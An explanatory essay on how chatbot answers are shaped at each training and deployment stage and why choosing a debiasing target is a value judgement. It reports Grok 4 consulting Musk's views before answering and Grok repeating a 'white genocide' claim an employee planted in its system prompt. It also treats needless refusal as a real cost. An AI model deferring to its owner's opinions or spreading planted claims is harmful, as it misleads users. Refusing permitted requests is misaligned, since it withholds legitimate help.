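# Who decides what an unbiased AI model says: debiasing as a value judgement

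## How a chatbot's answers are shaped and corrected

Debiasing an AI model means deliberately changing the model, or the software around it, to make its outputs less biased. Every such correction moves the outputs towards a target, which is a pattern its makers prefer, such as equal numbers of men and women in pictures of doctors or equal room for both sides in an answer about abortion. People disagree about what the target should be, partly because they mean different things by bias. They also disagree about who is entitled to choose it.

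Chatbots have turned the question of what counts as unbiased into a public dispute. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and similar chatbots are each built on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Several rounds of training, followed by written instructions and filters, shape a chatbot's answers, and people make choices at each of these stages that can change an answer.

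A chatbot asked whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour may recommend a rise, recommend against one, set out both cases, or decline to discuss it. The question is partly factual, since economists can study what happened to pay, prices and jobs where states raised their own minimums. It also requires a value judgement about how much a lost job should weigh against better pay for the people who keep theirs.

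### Pretraining on text

Developers begin by collecting an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They then repeatedly adjust the model's numbers to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet hold a conversation. Given the minimum wage question, a base model might continue with a newspaper column in favour, a column against, or another survey question. How often it produces each depends on its training text.

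Data curators choose that text. They decide which sources to include, what to filter out as low quality and which collections to use more than once. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the published training data of three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about one pretraining document in twenty leaned left or right. Among those, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the collection.

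The same researchers put 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites to the models, in dozens of wordings and more than two thousand times each. The answers mostly favoured a larger welfare state and opposed free-market economic policy, the two areas closest to the minimum wage. Across eight policy areas, the stances in the models' answers correlated strongly with those in their training documents, at 0.88 on average. Each model's correlation is based on eight points, and Ceron and colleagues caution that it does not show what would happen if someone changed the data.

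Their comparison of the collections suggests that a curator's ordinary filtering does not decide a model's politics. Different teams assembled the collections with different filters, and the resulting stances still leaned the same way. A curator who wanted a different balance would probably have to create it deliberately, for example by giving some documents more weight. The researchers ask developers to document what is in the data, but do not recommend adjusting its balance, and they think complete political neutrality is out of reach.

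### Fine-tuning on examples

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies, written by employees, hired contractors or another AI model. Whoever writes the reply to a question about wages can make a recommendation, summarize both sides or politely refuse, and the model then takes the same approach to questions the examples don't cover.

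Very little of this material is political. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning set, under 3% of the sampled documents had a political lean. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, and on five of the eight policy areas, including social welfare, the set's documents expressed significantly stronger stances than the pretraining text. This ratio may not reflect anyone's decision. A team that gathers examples to teach helpfulness also gets whatever politics those examples contain, and it won't know the balance unless someone counts.

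### Training on ratings

In the next round, the model produces two or more answers to the same request and a rater marks the best one. Developers use thousands of these choices to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well on that model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

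Suppose a rater compares two draft answers about the minimum wage. One reviews the evidence and recommends $15 an hour. The other gives the best arguments on each side without recommending a figure. The rater's guideline favours the first draft if it rewards directness and the second if it rewards balance. The policy staff who write the guideline therefore have more influence over the answer than any single rater, although a rater's own view may decide the choice when the guideline doesn't cover it.

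Some raters are AI models, which compare answers against written principles. Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a constitution. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the document to generate training text and to rank responses. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding the model for treating different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. In the minimum wage example, this reward favours the two-sided draft.

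OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes in unusual detail who decides what it says. Anyone at the company may propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from departments including research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications give input before a broad group of them approves the final version. The company writes that what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" is "the product of inherently value-laden decision-making", meaning that it rests on judgements about what is good or important that facts alone do not settle. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, listed "Assume an objective point of view" as a default. Applying that default still required someone to decide, for example, whether an objective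 answer about the minimum wage may end in a recommendation.

Researchers have not agreed on how much of a model's lean comes from these later rounds, together called post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the finished chat versions from the same developers. They described clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and made each model choose which side had acted more justifiably. Most of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, the three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models in its favour. Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, shifted the most, from no significant preference to odds of about 18 to 1 for China.

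That conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that political stances are already present after pretraining, because one team asked about domestic policy and the other about international disputes. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have leanings that a forced choice fails to bring out, and seven small models are a limited sample. On present evidence, it is reasonable to think that pretraining gives a model a leaning on familiar policy questions and that post-training can strengthen it or, on some subjects, create a new one, so both stages probably shape an answer about the minimum wage.

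### The system prompt

Once training ends, the model's numbers stay fixed, but the company can still change the model's behaviour with a system prompt. This is a block of instructions that the software places before the user's first message in every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) explains that the company uses system prompts to supply current information, such as the date, and to encourage certain habits. Anthropic also uses them to repeat its instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on its website. An employee can edit a system prompt in minutes, which is much faster and cheaper than retraining the model.

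A system prompt can completely determine which side a model argues on the minimum wage. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used two nearly identical system prompts in a persuasion experiment about raising the federal minimum wage to $15. One told the model to persuade the user to support the policy and the other to oppose it. Without such an instruction, models tend towards the middle. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested models in role-play scenarios that included a proposed minimum wage rise, and found that most reasoned through both sides and settled on some compromise, with Grok the usual exception.

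Grok is also the best-documented case of a company steering political answers in this way. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters asked the model 41 political questions under the successive system prompts xAI used in 2025. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt had not undone all the effects of training. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

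Those edits came from both senior and mid-level people at xAI. Some followed public complaints by the company's owner, Elon Musk. In May 2025 an employee, acting alone, inserted a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the passage. Grok also had some leanings that nobody wrote into it. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model searched for what the company or Musk had said on the topic. xAI fixed this by adding a line to the system prompt instructing the model to rely on independent analysis.

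Other businesses build products on these models and write their own system prompts. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of these outside developers, then those of users. A few hard rules apply to everyone, but objectivity is only a default that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover what others build. A restaurant association could run an assistant that argues against a higher minimum wage, and a trade union could use the same model to argue for one.

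### Filters on inputs and outputs

The last layer is a classifier outside the model, usually a smaller model that sorts text into categories. It checks the user's message or the model's answer, and based on the result, the software may block the exchange, substitute a stock reply or add a warning for the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists half a dozen reminders that the company may send to the model when a classifier is triggered or another condition is met. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for breaches of its election rules, which forbid deceptive campaigns and false information about voting.

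Filters like these would let through a plain question about the minimum wage but might block a request for hundreds of letters from invented constituents. Policy staff decide what the filters block, and they could decide differently. If they set the filters to block every political question, users would get a refusal no matter how well the model had been trained to answer.

### What users can see

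These layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. The US government opened a chatbot on its America.gov website on 29 September 2026. Asked that day about fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it does not comment on past elections. The Straits Times, in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), could not establish whether the administration had altered the settings. A new system prompt and a new filter would have looked the same to a user.

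Companies disclose some of this. Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that it does not do so for its coding and office agents. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, but says it leaves out much of the training process and some internal policy distinctions. Training data is harder to obtain. Of the three models that Ceron and colleagues studied, only OLMo 3 had complete data for every stage they wanted to compare. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about the minimum wage has no practical way to learn which example, rating or instruction shaped the answer.

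### The right target and the right to set it

All of these choices raise two separate questions. The first is which answer, or range of answers, a chatbot should aim to give to the minimum wage question. The second is who may set that target for everybody else. This is a question of legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision for others, and a person or body can have that right and still decide badly.

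People can agree on how a chatbot should answer but disagree about who should decide. A union organiser and a restaurant owner might both want it to give the strongest cases for and against a higher minimum wage and recommend nothing. The owner thinks the company may make that rule, because the chatbot is its product and dissatisfied customers can leave. The organiser thinks no private firm should decide how a whole country hears about wages, and wants an elected body to do it. Conversely, two people may both accept the company's right to decide, while one wants the two-sided summary and the other wants a recommendation wherever the evidence supports one.

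Real disputes often mix the two. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy against the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Someone who thinks accuracy is the right target could make the same objection. Meanwhile, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a researcher who studies the political views of AI models, technology executives "are effectively left to decide" the models' ideological direction for lack of better tools. Whether they have the right to decide it is a separate question.

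More than a billion people now use AI systems, and companies and governments openly dispute what an unbiased answer from one would be. Anthropic publishes scores for how evenly its models treat opposing political views. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC's proposal would treat both answers that reflect "ideological objectives" and some training against discriminatory answers as possible breaches of federal law. The law firm ZwillGen replied in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that a model has no neutral original state from which developers could depart.

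## What makes an answer biased

The FTC and its critics disagree about the baseline for judging bias. Most accusations of bias against chatbots have the same problem. Someone who calls an answer biased thinks it departs from some baseline, and nobody can assess the accusation without knowing what that baseline is.

### Bias as departure from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly builds a general theory on this idea in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). As Johnson (2024) explains in *Varieties of Bias*, Kelly defines bias as a "systematic departure" from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A norm is a rule about how something ought to go. It may concern truth, such as believing what the evidence supports, or morality, such as treating people with respect. Because the departure has to be systematic, a referee is biased if their mistakes keep favouring the home team, but not if the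 mistakes are random.

The definition helps explain why two people can read the same answer and accuse each other of bias. Each measures the answer against a norm the other may reject. Johnson adds that people tend to check their own opinions against their own norms, find a match and conclude they are unbiased.

Some cases fit the definition badly. A person who always mispronounces a name departs systematically from a norm but isn't biased. A critical review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a referee who misunderstands one rule of basketball and misapplies it to both teams equally often. Under Kelly's definition, this referee is biased, though most people would call the referee incompetent instead. Kelly replies that he wants to capture the important idea behind the word, even if that means departing from ordinary usage in borderline cases. The example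 still suggests a useful refinement, because charges of bias are usually about favouring one side, group or outcome over another, and charges against chatbots nearly always are.

Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony argue instead that a bias is whatever allows a mind or machine to settle on one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. For example, people see bumps and dents in flat, shaded circles because human vision assumes that light comes from above. Biases of this kind can be useful, and learning algorithms need them to generalise from old examples to new ones. Kelly objects in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many standard cases of bias are not best understood in this way. The disagreement makes little difference to anyone correcting a chatbot. Nobody wants to remove every assumption from a model, so a developer who accepts Johnson's account still needs a norm to decide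 which biases to remove.

### Six baselines for a picture of a nurse

Suppose researchers ask an image model for a picture of a nurse several thousand times, and 8% of the pictures show a man. Men make up 12% of nurses in the users' country and 5% of the nurses in the captioned pictures and text that the model learned from. These invented figures allow a comparison of six baselines that people use when they call a model biased.

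| Baseline | What it requires here | Verdict on the model's 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world distribution | 12% men, as in the workforce | Too low by 4 points |
| Equal shares | 50% men | Too low by 42 points |
| Training data | 5% men | Too high by 3 points |
| Statistical error | A match with the quantity the model is estimating | Depends on which quantity that is |
| Avoidance of harm | The share that does least damage to a group | Depends on what the pictures do to people |
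| Users' expectations | What people reasonably expect when they ask for a nurse | Depends on the users and what they have been told |

A developer would have to add men to match the workforce, but remove some to match the training data.

Statisticians have an exact formula for bias, the average estimate minus the true value, but it works only after someone has said what the model is supposed to estimate. If the pictures are an estimate of the workforce, the bias is 8 − 12, or minus 4 points. If they are an estimate of the training data, it is 8 − 5, or plus 3. During pretraining, the model estimates the text itself, but few people who ask for a picture of a nurse want an estimate of how often men appear in captions.

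Models don't automatically match their training data either. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir describe a collection of images in which cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on it widened the disparity to 68%. A model can exaggerate a disparity like this by always choosing the most likely option. If it always drew the most likely kind of nurse, it would never draw a man, whether men made up 5% or 40% of the nurses in its data.

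Using the real world as a baseline requires choosing which place and period to match. *Dubious Debiasing*, by Anthis, Lum and colleagues, leaves open whether a model's pictures of chief executives should show the sexes equally or follow the proportions where the user lives. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini was varying race and gender in pictures of soldiers and politicians from historical settings where nearly all of them had been white men. Such variation is easier to defend in pictures of present-day nurses than in those historical ones.

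The aim of avoiding harm doesn't determine what percentage of pictured nurses should be men. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of someone who is used to thinking of nurses as women and mistakes a male nurse for a doctor. To choose a percentage that would reduce such mistakes, a developer would need to know how pictures affect them, which workforce statistics can't show. The developer might also care more about whether men appear at all than about their average share. If the model drew ten nurses in each picture and chose the sex of each independently, 28% of the pictures would contain no men even at the workforce rate of 12%, and 43% would contain none at 8%.

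The baseline in the US government's proposal is what users expect. The FTC's announcement (2026) refers to "reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy". But a teacher who wants pictures of nurses for a careers lesson expects different ones from a historian illustrating a chapter. Companies can also change what users expect. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company could avoid deception under the draft by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users would otherwise expect. The same pictures, with an even mix of male and female nurses, could then be deceptive before the company made these disclosures and acceptable afterwards.

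### Why choosing a target is a value judgement

The nurse example is one case of a general argument:

1. Calling an output biased presupposes a norm.
2. Several defensible norms conflict.
3. Data alone cannot choose between them.
4. Choosing a target for a correction is therefore a value judgement.

It is hard to deny that bias presupposes a norm. "Men appear in 8% of the pictures" and "8% is more than 5%" are only descriptions. Neither becomes a complaint until someone adds that the share should be different. Much research on language models measures differences between groups, and Anthis and colleagues make the similar point that a difference is not unfair merely because it exists.

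In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural-language processing, the field that builds software for handling text and speech. They found that many of the papers did not say which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. Poibeau, in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, recalls that most lacked a clear motivation and overlooked relevant sociology. For example, a paper might measure how strongly a model associates "nurse" with "she" and then present a method for weakening the association. The method might help if the worry is that men are put off nursing, but it might do nothing if the worry is that employers underpay work they associate with women. Readers cannot tell whether the method succeeded unless they know which problem it was meant to solve.

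Defensible norms may not really conflict, because a model can sometimes follow different norms in different settings. For example, it can match the actual makeup of the workforce in a statistics lesson and show an even mix in a recruitment poster. A user's stated purpose often determines which norm applies, but many requests don't state one, so the model still needs a default.

Some conflicts are also mathematical. Anthis and colleagues cite proofs that several standard measures of fairness cannot all hold at once in realistic conditions. Imagine a college that uses a model to choose students for a nursing course. Of 100 women who apply, 60 would finish the course, and of 100 men, 30 would. A model that predicted this perfectly would admit 60 women and 30 men, making no mistakes but admitting women at twice the rate of men. To admit 45 of each, it would have to reject 15 women who would have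 finished and accept 15 men who would not. The college can reasonably want both equal admission rates and equal error rates, but here it could get both only by ignoring who would finish, for example by holding a lottery.

More data can inform such a choice but cannot settle it. A study might find that boys who see pictures of male nurses are more likely to consider nursing. That would strengthen the case for showing more men, but only for someone who already thought more boys should consider it. A finding of no effect would weaken one reason for equal shares but would not affect the others.

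Rudolph and colleagues explain why accurate data may not settle whether an answer is biased. Some generalisations are false, as when a model uses "she" for 95% of nurses in a country where 85% are women. Others are true but depend on social arrangements that could change, as the 85% figure may. A few are true and stable, yet people can object to acting on them. Women are shorter than men on average, but a coach who leaves Jan out of a basketball team for that reason has treated her unfairly, since she may be taller than most men. More accurate data on average heights would not remove the objection, which rests on a moral norm about judging people individually.

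### Plain errors and legal rules

A critic could reply that some bias is plain error and involves no contestable values. ZwillGen describes how early face recognition systems, trained mostly on white men's faces, worked less well for women and for people with darker skin. Kodak similarly matched its colour film printing to an image of a white model, and darker skin came out badly. People with different politics can agree that a face recognition system should identify the right person and that a photograph should look like its subject.

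Face recognition errors are a good objection to the view that every charge of bias is a matter of opinion. A norm still applies, but almost everyone shares it, and the task determines the right answer. The developer does have to make a value judgement about how much to do about the fault. With a fixed budget, engineers might be able to reduce errors slightly for all users or greatly for the worst-served group. They would have to decide how much weight to give the worst-served users, even though no one disputes whose face is in the picture.

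The law settles some questions about bias. If a statute forbids employers to reject nurses for being men, the maker of a hiring tool doesn't need its own theory of fairness to know that the tool must not do so. Poibeau therefore wants developers to eliminate biases that cross legal and ethical limits, while those that merely reflect opinion may only need to be softened. The distinction is useful, although sorting difficult cases takes judgement.

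A law also contains a value judgement, which legislators have made on everyone's behalf, and two laws can require different things. Colorado passed an AI law to prevent discrimination, but the FTC says it appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC's draft policy statement would allow it to treat a company as deceptive for steering a model away from what consumers reasonably expect, even if the company does so to comply with state law. The FTC argues that federal law overrides Colorado's where they conflict. A court could decide which rule a company must obey without deciding which one describes an unbiased model.

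### Leaving the model alone

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by correcting nothing. Because nobody chose the 8%, leaving it in place can look neutral, unlike changing it to 12% or 50%.

The usual answer, which ZwillGen gives, is that a model has no natural state. Developers have to work to make it reliable even on questions with a known answer. Poibeau points out that even a filter for "good quality" text favours the language of educated, affluent people. In the nurse example, someone selected the image collections, and someone else decided how closely the model should stick to the most likely picture. Different decisions would have made 3% or 15% of the nurses men, without anyone having thought about nurses.

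So the 8% deserves no special weight just because it came before any correction, and the uncorrected model may be biased when measured against any of the six baselines. A developer who knows the figure and leaves it alone has also made a decision. That decision may be sensible, because corrections cost money and can make other answers worse, but the developer has to defend it on those grounds.

The argument still leaves differences between interventions. People can compare a model immediately before and after a change, and ask whether the company was honest about it. If a company advertised a chatbot as impartial and secretly instructed it to favour one party, it would deceive its customers, whatever the model was like before. The FTC's objection to undisclosed objectives could therefore hold even if models have no natural state, provided the agency compared what a company did with what it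 had told people. There are also still facts for a model to get right, such as the share of men in nursing, which is 12% in the example however the model was built.

### What a correction can throw away

A correction can also remove true information. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) call a language model descriptively accurate if it reflects how people use language, and normatively correct if it reflects how they ought to use it. Their main example is word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways are close together. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one such system completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The answer was sexist because it accurately reflected associations in the system's text.

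Developers who remove the association lose accurate information that other software may rely on and that researchers could use to study sexism. But if they keep it, products built on the system repeat the association to many more people, and some of those people's writing may become training data for the next model.

Deery and Bailey say the dilemma arises only when accuracy causes the bias. In the nurse example, moving from 8% to 12% men makes the pictures both more accurate about the workforce and less lopsided. Above 12%, the pictures become more balanced but less accurate. At 50%, viewers could no longer learn from them that few men become nurses. Google made a comparable choice when it raised the share of women in image results for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and a searcher who saw a much higher share in the results might underestimate the disparity. But Deery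 and Bailey doubt that the results were accurate enough before the change for the dilemma to apply fully.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already challenged the assumption of accuracy in 2021. They argued that web text underrepresents marginalised people and overrepresents racist and misogynistic views, so a model trained on it doesn't reflect how people in general speak. On that view, developers who leave a model uncorrected can't claim to be protecting an accurate record. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg responded that reflecting the language of the training text is at least as valid an aim as reflecting the world as it should be. Deery and Bailey accept that poor sampling makes a model inaccurate, but add that a model trained on everything people had ever said or written would still associate nurses with women. That seems right, so better sampling would not remove the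 dilemma.

Correcting a system's outputs for each task can avoid much of this problem, and Deery and Bailey prefer it to altering the underlying model. Software that transcribes a speech has to reproduce a sexist remark, because readers need to know what the speaker said, but a chatbot asked how wives should behave should not offer the same remark as advice. Some corrections add information. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", but Google Translate used to turn "O bir doktor" into "He is a doctor". In 2018 Google began to offer both versions, which is fairer and a better translation. But when Deery and Bailey had the system translate a Turkish passage about John's brother, a nurse, into English, it still called him "she".

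A chatbot can also explain its answer. It could draw equal numbers of male and female nurses and add that men are 12% of the profession. The dilemma is hardest to avoid when a system gives a single output with no room for explanation, as an image search does.

### Some targets are better than others

Poibeau concludes that developers would need a norm to debias a model, and that no such norm exists. The argument from conflicting norms supports only the weaker claim that there is no single norm everyone agrees on. People also disagree about how to punish crimes, but it doesn't follow that every punishment is equally just. Kelly's definition refers to *genuine* norms for a related reason. An employer who believed that only women should be nurses might call a model biased for drawing any nurses as men, but the employer would be wrong.

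Developers can give better or worse reasons for a target, and other people can check them. A target may rest on a false claim about the world, defeat the purpose of the request, hurt the people it was supposed to help or be inconsistent with the developer's other targets. A company whose image model matched the workforce for nurses but showed equal numbers of men and women as chief executives would owe its users an explanation. It might say that women have faced barriers to running companies that men have not faced in nursing, and critics could dispute that history or ask why it should affect a picture. A model that drew no male nurses would be much harder to defend, because its share of men would be lower than in the workforce, the training data or an equal split.

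## How each kind of correction builds in a judgement

Correcting a model still requires value judgements after a developer has chosen a target, even though the work can look like engineering. Staff give some texts more weight, adjust a filter or rewrite an instruction, then measure the result. Each of these methods depends on people to decide things it cannot determine, such as how serious a mistake is or what a word means.

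### Reweighting the training text

Reweighting makes some training examples count more and others less. Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts about a proposed policy, of which 700 support it and 300 oppose it. The formula for the weight of each text is:

weight = target share ÷ current share

If the developer wants the two sides to count equally, each supporting text gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71, and each opposing text gets 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67. The 700 supporting texts then count as 500, and so do the 300 opposing ones. If 60% of voters and 90% of the experts who answered a survey support the policy, the developer could instead use either figure as the target for the supporting texts' weighted share.

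| Target | Share in favour | Weight of a supporting text | Weight of an opposing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| The electorate | 60% | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Surveyed experts | 90% | 1.29 | 0.33 |

An opposing text counts five times as much under the equal target as under the expert target. Every row uses the same formula, and neither the formula nor the 1,000 texts determines which row the developer should use.

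Before calculating any weights, the developer also has to sort the texts into two groups and decide where to put an article that supports a weaker version of the policy. Another choice is whether to count texts or words. Models learn from words, so if the supporting texts are twice as long on average, equal numbers of texts still give the model twice as many supporting words.

Weighting a whole group also amplifies everything in it. If a third of the opposing texts are abusive, a weight of 1.67 gives the abuse more influence along with the arguments. The developer could remove the abusive texts first, but would then need a rule for telling abuse from harsh criticism.

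### Refusing requests

A refusal policy can fail by letting the model give a harmful answer or by making it refuse a harmless request. How strict the policy should be depends on how bad each mistake is.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer would cause harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal. For simplicity, assume that harmless answers and justified refusals cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing is the cheaper option when:

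*pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version of this rule for software that sorts cases into two classes. The threshold depends only on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. If harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

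Two companies might agree that one in five requests for jokes about religion would lead to an answer that hurts someone. The first company uses the 1:9 ratio, which treats a harmful answer as nine times as bad as a needless refusal. For every 100 requests, it calculates a penalty of 180 for answering them all (20 harmful answers at 9 each) and 80 for refusing them all, so its model refuses. The second company treats the two mistakes as equally bad. It calculates a penalty of 20 for answering and 80 for refusing, so its model answers. Both companies choose the option with the lower penalty, but they disagree about how much an offensive joke matters.

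The weights given to different errors can also produce a slant that nobody wrote into the policy. If staff rate the harm of a joke about one religion at 9 and about another at 3, and the harm of a wrongful refusal at 1 in both cases, the threshold for refusing is a 10% chance of harm for the first religion and 25% for the second. A request with a 20% chance of harm then gets a refusal for the first religion and a joke for the second. The company might have a good reason for the difference, such as more violence against followers of the first religion, but it would need to give that reason.

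Reweighting can build in the same judgement about costs. A standard classifier in effect uses a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved that a developer can get the effect of a 0.1 threshold by multiplying the weight of the harmless training examples by one ninth, the ratio of the two costs. For the standard methods he examined, he recommended leaving the training data alone and applying the costs after training. That also makes the judgement easier for critics to inspect and dispute, because the 1:9 ratio is stated rather than hidden in thousands of example weights.

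Developers have also moved away from a simple choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It rewards helpful answers, including partial ones and safe alternatives, and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. GPT-5 was more helpful than the earlier o3 model, and its remaining failures were less severe. The method avoids many needless refusals, but someone still has to decide how severe each kind of output is and how much helpfulness can offset that severity.

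A model may not act on the weights a company assigns to different mistakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told six models how many points they would gain or lose for correct, incorrect and refused answers. The models did not refuse at the rates that would have earned the most points, whether the penalty for mistakes was high or low. The questions had right and wrong answers, so the results are only limited direct evidence about harmful requests. They do suggest that a company should check the relative weights implied by its model's behaviour, as well as those in its policy.

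### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists, as scientists, have to make value judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, he reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

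For example, suppose tests on samples show that a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate ball bearings are equally likely to be free of faults. A scientist might reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine could paralyse a child.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. A doctor may want a batch of vaccine for a child, while a vet wants the same batch for a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is safe may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will fail either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist reports the probability, each can apply their own values.

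A chatbot can follow Jeffrey's advice on many factual questions. It can say how likely economists think a higher minimum wage is to reduce employment, without claiming that it would. Even then it has to choose words such as "unlikely" or "some risk", and people act on those words. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they must report their results.

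Jeffrey's solution of reporting a probability and letting someone else decide doesn't work for refusals, because the software itself must either send the answer or withhold it. The model could tell the user that there is a 20% chance of misuse and let the user choose, but that would amount to answering, because the user's intentions are in doubt. A company could pass uncertain requests to human reviewers, but the reviewers would need a threshold of their own, and the company would need another to decide which requests to pass on.

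Jeffrey also accepted that a scientist might make a separate decision for each use. Developers do something like this when they let a medical company set looser rules for its chatbot than a children's publisher would want. The people who decide how serious each kind of mistake would be then know more about who is asking. But a user who gives no context still gets the developer's default.

Reporting probabilities raises a further difficulty. Rudner had pointed out that a scientist who gives a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey denied that scientists needed to accept even that, but considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows how values can enter before anyone calculates a probability. Her example is a 1978 study of rats that had been given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two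 years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists working from a new written classification still disagreed, and settled the diagnoses by majority vote.

Calling every borderline growth harmless would make dioxin look safer and could lead to weak regulation, while calling them all cancers would protect public health but could impose unnecessary costs on industry. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to weigh these consequences when they judged uncertain slides. She accepts that hiding which rats received dioxin can help prevent wishful thinking, but in this study other liver damage revealed which rats had received the higher doses.

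The people who label examples for a chatbot's safety filter are in much the same position as the pathologists. If they mark every borderline joke as harmful, the filter will assign higher probabilities of harm, and the model will refuse more often even at the same threshold. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues more generally that machine learning involves inductive risk, and that values influence the data, the design choices inside the process, and the final decisions.

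The philosopher Isaac Levi also defended value-free science, arguing that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards, such as rejecting a hypothesis when a test gives a p-value below 5%, and so need not weigh the ethics of each case. A labelling guide could similarly spare individual labellers from making value judgements, but whoever wrote the guide would still have made one, as would whoever chose the 5% threshold.

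### Which positions models will argue for

Refusals and other training choices can affect which political positions people can get a model to argue for. In political theory, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas a society finds acceptable at a given time. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured a similar window for 27 language models from eight providers.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi asked each model for a short essay on each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The models wrote first without a role and then in extreme political roles such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian". GPT-3.5 Turbo rated whether each essay agreed with its statement. In a check of 248 essays, it matched the researchers' own agree-or-disagree judgements about 90%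 of the time. The researchers then plotted the positions each model reached and calculated how much of the political map those positions covered.

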